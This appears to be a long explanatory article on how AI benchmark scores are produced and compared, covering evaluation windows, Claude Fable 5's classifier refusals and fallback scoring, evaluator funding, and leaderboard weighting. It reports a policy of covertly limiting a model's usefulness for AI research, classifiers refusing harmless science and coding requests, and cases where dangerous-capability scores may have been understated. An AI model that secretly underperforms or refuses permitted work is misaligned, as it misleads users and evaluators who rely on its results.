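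With those caveats, most of the periods look short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. In this table, only GPT-5's period was that long, and only counting from the day METR first got access. A week is also close to the minimum for METR's time-horizon process, assuming no equipment breaks and there is no second checkpoint to test.

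Sometimes the evaluator gives up without reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment.

### Which score describes Claude Fable 5?

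Early access is of little use to testers if the model won't answer their questions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of trusted partners received. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked whether each prompt involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering.

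*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that the effect of a flagged prompt depended on how the tester reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. A flagged prompt sent through the API, the programming interface that most evaluators use, produced a refusal. The tester could then pass the question to Opus 4.8, an option known as fallback, or count the refusal as a failure.

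Artificial Analysis, which had tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before launch, allowed fallback to Opus 4.8 and published scores that combined both models' answers. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 ranked first with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. Counting the fallback tasks as failures could have lowered its score by several points and removed much of that lead. Anthropic had said that fallback would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which is compatible with the 8% figure because few ordinary users ask as many graduate-level science questions as a benchmark does.

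Vals AI also used fallback for the release-day scores in its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and published a second set that counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without on Vals AI's overall index, which covers mainly professional work. But on GPQA Diamond, it scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without, ranking 94th.

The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It refused at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% (55.56 / 62.4) and 100%.

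The 94th place is therefore a fair warning to a chemist who plans to use the API without fallback, but it is not evidence that Fable 5 was bad at science. The 93.18% is a fair forecast for a customer with fallback switched on, though a different and cheaper model produced two-fifths of that score. Neither figure measures the underlying model's ability across the whole test. Outsiders couldn't measure it by testing Mythos 5 either, because Anthropic had not released that model to the public.

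The most informative report of a model's capability would give the share of questions refused, the model's accuracy on the rest, and rival models' accuracy on those same remaining questions. Rivals need rescoring because the classifiers don't refuse questions at random. If they removed mostly biology and chemistry, Fable 5's 89–100% would apply mainly to physics, and rivals might also score higher or lower on the remaining questions than on the full set.

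Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, did something close to this. It reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. On the tasks Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. (Weighting the two Fable 5 rates by a 35% refusal share would give 21.0%, so the combined figure must rest on a different count.) The separate rates show that Fable 5 nearly matched GPT-5.5 and clearly beat Opus 4.8 on the tasks it completed itself, which a reader could not have learned from the combined figure alone.

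Anthropic reported cybersecurity results separately for the underlying model, Mythos 5, and the product, Fable 5. According to the system card, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributed to classifiers that kept handing the work over to Opus 4.8.

ARC Prize published no verified score for Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize's policy is to send its semi-private questions only to providers that agree to retain nothing, so it declined to run the test. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. METR also needs zero retention for its private tasks, so a rule like Anthropic's can keep out the evaluators whose questions are hardest to train on.

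*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic was abandoning a policy of secretly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research. A tester who logged every refusal would still have missed this limit, which may have made any early score on AI-research tasks too low. Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a switch to an Opus model and, as its revision note records, updated the system card to match.

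On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended them for everyone. Outsiders had had three days to test Fable 5. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A June score that counted refusals as failures might therefore have been too high for the version sold under the same name in July.

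By September, Vals AI had also adopted the practice of publishing two scores. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback and 79.03% with fallback counted as failure. Fallback affected 23 of the 267 tasks, and the difference between the scores equals 16 tasks, so the older models completed 16 of the 23.

### Who pays the evaluators

AI companies also supply some of the money for testing their models. Artificial Analysis's founders told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on its public site. Its revenue comes from business subscriptions and private testing, and some of the private clients are AI companies. Sacra's business profile *Vals AI* lists AI developers among that firm's customers too, and describes its public benchmarks as a way to win trust that brings in no direct revenue. Vals raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million.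 Krishnan wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals's results in their model cards.

Neither arrangement is evidence of a biased score. Both firms depend on buyers believing their numbers, so they have a strong reason to report scores honestly, but they also have a reason to avoid annoying the developers who are their customers. Early access creates the same pressure even without payment, because a developer can refuse an evaluator early access to its next release.

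METR and ARC Prize both raise donations. ARC Prize's come from individuals, foundations and AI developers. It discloses its donors, bars them from delaying or editing results, and requires staff and board members with a stake in a developer to stay out of decisions about testing that developer's models. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how such an arrangement can go wrong. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, and Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI later measured a much lower score for the released model. The public did not learn that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after the December report, when an acknowledgement appeared in the fifth revision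 of Epoch AI's paper. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians had not known about the funding, and most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had failed to tell the mathematicians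 that an AI company was the sponsor, although the contract did not prevent it from doing so, and promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset in future.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if it kept that promise, it had an advantage over its rivals, because a developer that has the questions and answers can use them to choose between checkpoints, prompts or harnesses without training on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but wrote that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the holdout set.

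That check could detect wholesale memorisation, but it could easily miss a modest advantage. Suppose a model scored 25% on the 250 problems that OpenAI held in full and 15% on the 50 in the holdout set. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/50), or 5.7 points, so the 10-point gap could still be due to chance.

In June 2026, Epoch AI used its freedom to publish when it reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 13 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hardest tier. OpenAI's funding evidently did not stop Epoch AI from reporting a rival's lead, but this doesn't show how much early access to the problems helped OpenAI's own scores.

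## How far do developers' figures differ from independent ones?

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, developers' scores average about one percentage point higher than independent ones. On tests that depend more on the harness and computing power, gaps have reached 10 or even 20 points. Sometimes the independent score is higher. For most published results, nobody has taken a second measurement.

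### Close agreement on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for models released between 2023 and 2025. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
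| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The French company Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers themselves.

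For each of the eight models, Epoch AI ran a z-test. It divided the gap by the standard error to calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05, and none of the eight p-values was close to that threshold. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by having a model answer each question many times and submitting the majority answer.

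However, this test could have detected only a large exaggeration. Grok 4's published score would have had to differ from Epoch AI's by at least 3.9 points to count as significant, and Opus 4.1's by at least 6.3. With a typical standard error of 2.7 points, the test would have missed a 3-point exaggeration about four times in five.

Pooling the models gives a more precise estimate. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors in the seven gaps are independent, that average has a standard error of 1.0 points and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.1 points. The data would then be compatible with anything from no exaggeration to a habitual exaggeration of 3 points.

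The independence assumption is doubtful, and Epoch AI's standard errors are poorly suited to this comparison. They follow a published method that allows for chance in which questions were included in the test. But the developers used the same 198 questions, so that chance raised or lowered both scores together and mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The seven gaps support this, since their standard deviation is only 1.0 point, whereas the standard errors would suggest about 2.7. Based on this spread, the average gap has a standard error of 0.4 points, and chance would produce an average so far from zero only about 2% of the time.

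Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every score. If Epoch AI's prompt lowered every model's score by a point, all seven gaps would be a point too large, and their average would be too. So developers' scores on this test are probably about a point higher than Epoch AI's, but the cause could be either the developers' testing or Epoch AI's. One point is about two questions out of 198, too little to matter to most readers.

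Taking one model per developer also left out at least one clear disagreement. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the difference to evaluation settings, but couldn't be more specific because evaluators often don't report the prompt or the randomness setting.

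Even a perfect match on GPQA Diamond would reveal little about other benchmarks, because its harness does so little. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15%. OpenAI (2025) reported an even wider range for its small reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 39% with a public harness and 61% with an internal one, both at high reasoning effort. An outsider using the public harness could therefore have reported a score 22 points below OpenAI's best without either side making a mistake.

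Developers and independent evaluators can get similar scores when they use similar setups. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's press draft gave GPT-6 Astra 98.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, close to the 99.9% that ARC Prize measured with OpenAI's harness.

### A wider comparison finds a larger gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, makes a broader comparison. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In 194 such pairs, the developer's score was 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). Donahue was mainly interested in the race between the United States and China, and found no significant difference between the two countries' developers in how far their scores exceeded independent ones.

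An average excess of 5 points is much more than Epoch AI found, and the range of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. But the figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that language models did much of the matching, which is hard when one source lists "GPT-5 (high)" and another "gpt-5-high". Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in how it selected model versions and an arbitrary rule for outliers. Many of the 194 pairs must also share a benchmark, so they are not all independent evidence.

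The methodology page contradicts the headline result, an average gap of 5.0 points, by describing a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average. The 0.2-point gap comes from the page's worked example, the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis.

Most of the independent scores in the project's database come from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same standard way. The 5-point gap therefore probably comes largely from the difference between a developer's preferred setup and a plain one. It can help predict outside test results, but it is not an estimate of dishonesty.

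### Most scores have nothing to be compared with

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting format and presents the largest audit of published scores. Anka Reuel, a lead author, also criticised OpenAI's system card for Astra. The audit covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark.

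When only one party has reported a result, that party is usually not the developer. The share of results that come only from developers is highest for agentic benchmarks, in which a model has to act, at 15.1%, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The corpus contains thousands of little-known open models that appear on only one leaderboard. Famous models get far more attention. For GPT-5, 19 organisations had reported results, and only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI. But on some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, the audit found only OpenAI's figure.

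The audit gives two very different rates of disagreement for the few pairs with several reporters. In both rates, scores are divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the measure's range, which is 5 points for a percentage.

| What the audit counted | Total | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party | about 900 | 7.2% (about 65) |
| Groups of scores for the same model, benchmark and measure, from more than one organisation | 181 | 51.9% (94) |

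The definitions in the paper's appendix suggest why the rates differ so much. Two parties might report different scores from the same benchmark, such as an overall score and a score for only the algebra questions. The audit can't find a divergence in such a pair, but the pair still counts towards the 900. The 51.9% covers only cases with two scores to compare. The 181 groups come from at most 181 pairs, so some 700 of the 900 pairs apparently offered no comparison. Leaving those out, at least 36% of the pairs diverged (65 of at most 181).

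On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 models, but only 12 models had scores from both the developer and an outsider. Six models had divergent scores. That is 4% of the 166, and it would be half of the 12 if all six were among them, but they may not be.

The higher rate is therefore more relevant to a reader who has two comparable scores, but it doesn't mean that half of all developers' scores fail an outside check. The paper's example of divergence on MMLU-Pro involves two outsiders. The model-hosting company Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. This doesn't fit the appendix, which defines a party by its relation to the developer and so suggests that each comparison is between a developer and an outsider. The rates also don't show which side had the higher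 score.

Even a 41-point gap may not be a disagreement, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the two organisations may have tested different ones. Reuel and colleagues checked how well their software matched names by labelling samples of 200 by hand. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures and only 77.4% of benchmarks. The software creates a false divergence when it merges two different benchmarks, and it can hide a real one when it splits a benchmark in two.

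The 5-point threshold also ignores sampling error, as the authors acknowledge. Suppose two evaluators each run the same model once, in the same way, on the same questions, and the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread. Their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 54% of the time on a 50-question test, 22% on a 198-question test and 5% on a 500-question test. The audit compares the highest score with the lowest, so the chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of organisations that report. On a test with thousands of questions, a 4-point gap would be far too large for chance to explain, but the audit would count it as agreement.

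Better documentation would help to separate these causes, but very little exists. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, the audit required only the randomness setting and the maximum answer length. For agentic benchmarks, it also required the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the model. The plan and the limits were always missing.

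For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing details may be in system cards or footnotes that the database doesn't include. But a reader who finds two conflicting scores in the public record will seldom find enough information next to them to work out why they differ.

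### OpenAI's FrontierMath scores

The best-known dispute over a developer's figures concerned OpenAI's o3, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in the company's December 2024 demonstration (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, *OpenAI's o3*, 2025).

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap. When OpenAI released it on 31 January 2025, it gave a provisional figure of more than 32% of the problems solved on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office, Epoch AI got 11%.

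These gaps of 15 and 21 points are too large to be sampling error, which would typically account for about 4 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. For o3, the model itself had also changed.

The change in question set can explain only part of the difference. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch AI later tested models on 290. If OpenAI used the 180, all of them remained in the larger set, and o3 could solve none of the new problems, its 45 correct answers would give it a score of 15.5% on the larger set. That score could fall to 12% if o3 had solved all ten of the problems that Epoch AI removed to publish as examples. Even this extreme and unlikely case leaves o3 above the 10% that Epoch AI measured. The same calculation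 gives o3-mini between 17% and 20%, well above Epoch AI's 11%.

Computation probably mattered more. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI replied to the essay that OpenAI had let its models reason for drastically longer than users could let them, and that the models often used the time to find and correct their own mistakes. OpenAI's December chart for o3 had shown two bars, a dark one at about 7% and a light one at 25%, with no clear explanation of the difference. The dark bar was probably the score for a single ordinary attempt. If so, OpenAI's comparable figure was close to what Epoch AI found four months later.

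Epoch AI's limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, may have widened the gap. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million, because more and more models were running out. The earlier tests presumably allowed about 100,000. The Python tool is a less likely explanation, because Epoch AI's harness has one too.

The two sets of results also differed on which problems o3-mini could solve. OpenAI reported more than 28% on the hardest of the three tiers, only slightly below its overall score. Epoch AI found a much higher success rate on the easiest tier than on the other two. A more generous setup apparently helped most on the hard problems, so lowering OpenAI's scores by the same proportion on every tier would not have produced Epoch AI's.

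OpenAI changed o3 in the four months between demonstrating it and releasing it. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, and that its results might differ from those in the demonstration.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested both the December model and the released o3, so its results give a better idea of how much the two differed. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) compares their scores on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original puzzle test. The December model scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with almost as much as OpenAI could supply. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

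OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the December model and the released one were different. The released model could also process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers could not buy the level of computation used in December. OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. The foundation now calls the December model "o3-preview" so that nobody mistakes its scores for the released model's.

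In this case an independent evaluator had verified the high scores from the start. The scores were correct for the model it tested, but that model never went on sale. Readers therefore need to know which model an evaluator tested, as well as who the evaluator was, to tell whether a figure applies to the product.

ARC Prize could not get a usable score for the released o3 at high effort. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how many of the missing answers would have been right. The foundation noticed that answers to easy tasks tended to come back first, which made the 82% unrepresentative, so it kept the result off its leaderboard.

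OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores from that period are now mainly of historical interest. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct solution to a faulty problem could have counted as a failure in either organisation's tests.

### When the outsider's score is too low

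Independent evaluators face technical problems that developers mostly don't, and nearly all of these problems lower the score. A lower independent score is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the developer's, nor is the gap necessarily due to exaggeration by the developer.

The simplest reason for a difference is a failed connection. When Epoch AI tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems never completed, even after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. The model scored 10%. Solving all 21 would have raised its score to 17%. A later run had no such trouble, and Epoch AI withdrew the first result. Grok 4 had errors on 8 of the 48 hardest problems, which Epoch AI also marked wrong, and it scored 2%, or one correct answer. Epoch AI tested both models soon after release, and said it scored Grok 4's errors this way because the evaluation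 was so urgent.

The way an evaluator connects to a model can change the model's score even when nothing fails. Many evaluators send their questions to every model in one common format, which saves work but may disable some of a model's features. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through its own interface than through the common one. OpenAI reports a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from developers, who have an interest in blaming the outsider's setup. But Epoch AI found a similar fault when it tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss through an intermediary. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

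Epoch AI tries to reproduce known scores before it trusts a new connection. This is sensible, but the known score is often the developer's own. If evaluators look for faults when their score is too low and stop when it matches, some of the agreement between developers' figures and independent ones results from this selective checking.

### When the developer's score is too low

A developer can also underestimate its own model. The clearest cases come from safety reports, in which developers describe their tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking or automating AI research.

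In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR had designed. The model scored 0.24, and the previous one, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from that older model on the same tasks. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the reason was not clear from its report. On GPQA, Anthropic's score for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 10 points higher than Epoch AI's.

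Meta's tests of its models' hacking abilities were further off. When other researchers repeated them with better methods for drawing out the models' abilities, the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The 5% was not evidence of safety, although those tests were apparently too easy for even a perfect score to indicate a serious danger.

A different scoring rule had a similar effect at Google DeepMind. The company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is often more realistic for such work, because a user can run a model repeatedly and keep the best result.

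Incentives may contribute to these low scores. A high score in an announcement helps sell the model, whereas a low score in a safety report supports the claim that the model doesn't need stricter safeguards, and the company loses no sales if its engineers stop tuning the harness early. None of these cases shows that a developer held back on purpose, and lack of time would explain them equally well. The cases are also hand-picked, and developers publish too little about how they elicit performance for anyone to work out how common the problem is.

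Some scores still understate a model's ability in 2026, including scores in ordinary tables. OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench run understated Astra's ability, and the turn limit on OpenAI's ExploitBench test roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score. No independent evaluator could have discovered the effect of that limit, because the test is internal to OpenAI.

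## How do leaderboards turn scores into a ranking?

Leaderboards rank models in a single list so readers don't have to compare dozens of scores. Some operators run every test themselves, some collect scores that others have published, and some rank models by users' votes.

A leaderboard operator that runs every test itself can test all models the same way. But it can still choose tests that have become too easy, give one test too much weight, or use a harness that suits some models better than others.

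A site that collects scores can cover more models for less money, but it mixes results from different harnesses, effort settings and dates. It can also attach a score to the wrong model or keep a figure that its source has since changed. Raschka's gallery of 110 model designs, a careful example, copies total scores from Artificial Analysis and records the index version and the date of copying (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). On 2 November 2026, six days after Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the index, only 15 entries had a score on it. The gallery also copies any estimates that Artificial Analysis shows for models it has not finished testing, and anyone who takes those numbers from the gallery may mistake them for measurements.

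Votes measure what users like, including tone and layout. Users can't always tell whether an answer is correct, so a model can do well on tests and less well with voters. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and came first in six of its ten tests. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, it ranked only seventh for coding on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them.

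### What goes into the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, with their weights:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete long office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 | yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 5% | 657 | 1 | yes |
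| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 5 | no |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | 132 | 3 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete command-line tasks | 10% | 66 | 3 | no |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on the command line | 15% | 70 | 3 | no |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 40 | 5 | yes |
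| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid made-up answers (5%) | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | yes |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | no |

Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the total. In version 4.3, the categories were agents (30%), coding (20%), general ability (30%) and scientific reasoning (20%), according to a company post archived by The Code. Either set of weights is defensible, because the operator chooses them based on its opinion of what matters.

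Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Raschka converts this rating to the same scale by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. In Raschka's example, this reproduces the official total almost exactly. The leading model on AA-Briefcase, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has a rating of 1812, which becomes 65.6 out of 100. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a rating of 1678, which becomes 58.9. After the 15% weighting, the gap between them adds one point to Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead in the index, but it would add two points if the conversion divided by 1,000 instead.

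How answers are graded can also affect a model's total score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older AI graders with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its agreement with human judgement, and updated another test. Most models' totals changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### How new weights can reverse the order

Suppose an index has three benchmarks, and its operator decides that science matters more than coding. These scores are invented:

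| | Coding | Science | Knowledge | Index with weights of 50/25/25 | Index with weights of 25/50/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 62 | 63.0 | 65.5 |

With the first set of weights, Model A's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5, and it leads by 4.5 points. With the second set, it trails by 5.5 points, although the underlying scores are the same.

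If one model beats another on every benchmark, changing the benchmarks' weights can't reverse their order. But this is rare among the best models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5, six models each led at least one of the nine tests.

An average also hides how much a model's scores vary between tests. The newsletter Interconnects argues against averaging evaluations because one result can be dramatically different without changing the total much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's total of 46, for example, doesn't show that it led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

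A model's score also depends on its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much. A ranking of models at their most expensive settings is a poor guide for someone who plans to use a cheaper setting.

### Astra's tie with its predecessor

On its release day, 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026), an article for a South Korean outlet, ranked Astra joint fifth among 202 models. *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, Artificial Analysis' page for the model, listed it as eighth. Both could be correct if four models were tied on 61 and the page listed Astra last among them.

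The result surprised people because OpenAI's president had called Astra a generational leap. Some critics blamed the index, and their criticism mattered in South Korea because the government had used the index to evaluate domestic models.

The day after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.2 of its index, which removed GPQA Diamond, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. After these changes, Astra led Sol by four points. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0, on which Astra scored 59% and Sol 40%. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) listed Astra six points ahead of Sol and tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's rank had improved even though its score had fallen from 61 to 53 in six days.

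Artificial Analysis said it had been planning the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. It had good reason to drop GPQA Diamond, which the best models had nearly mastered. Still, an operator that revises its index just after a surprising result risks adjusting it until the result looks right, even unintentionally.

Other evidence also suggests that the old mix of tests had missed an improvement. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's separate composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Artificial Analysis also kept GDPval-AA, a test of office work, even though Astra did worse on it than Sol, and version 4.2 still ranked Fable 5.1 first.

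Frequent revisions make it hard to compare scores from different months. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 57 points when it led the index in early 2026. By 30 September its score was 30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the earlier move to version 4.0 had cut the top score from 73 to about 50. On a single chart, these scores would make the models appear to get worse. With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index that tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

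### Kimi's fall in October

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 4 November. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and ranked it fourth out of 215. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) pointed out that no model due to have open weights had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. Willison placed it behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The two rankings perhaps differ because the official one counted different effort settings of a model as separate entries.

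On 27 October, four days after Kimi's release, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. Kimi dropped to 46 points and from fourth place to ninth, as Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*. Other models moved too:

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5, at launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
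| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 55 | +3 |

Artificial Analysis said that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one had widened from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one. Both figures count Kimi as open, although its weights weren't yet available to download. Among models whose weights were available, the gap was 26 points on the new version. It had been 12 on the old one, according to an article in The Decoder that Pearl quotes. A point on one version isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so neither comparison shows how much further behind open models are in practice.

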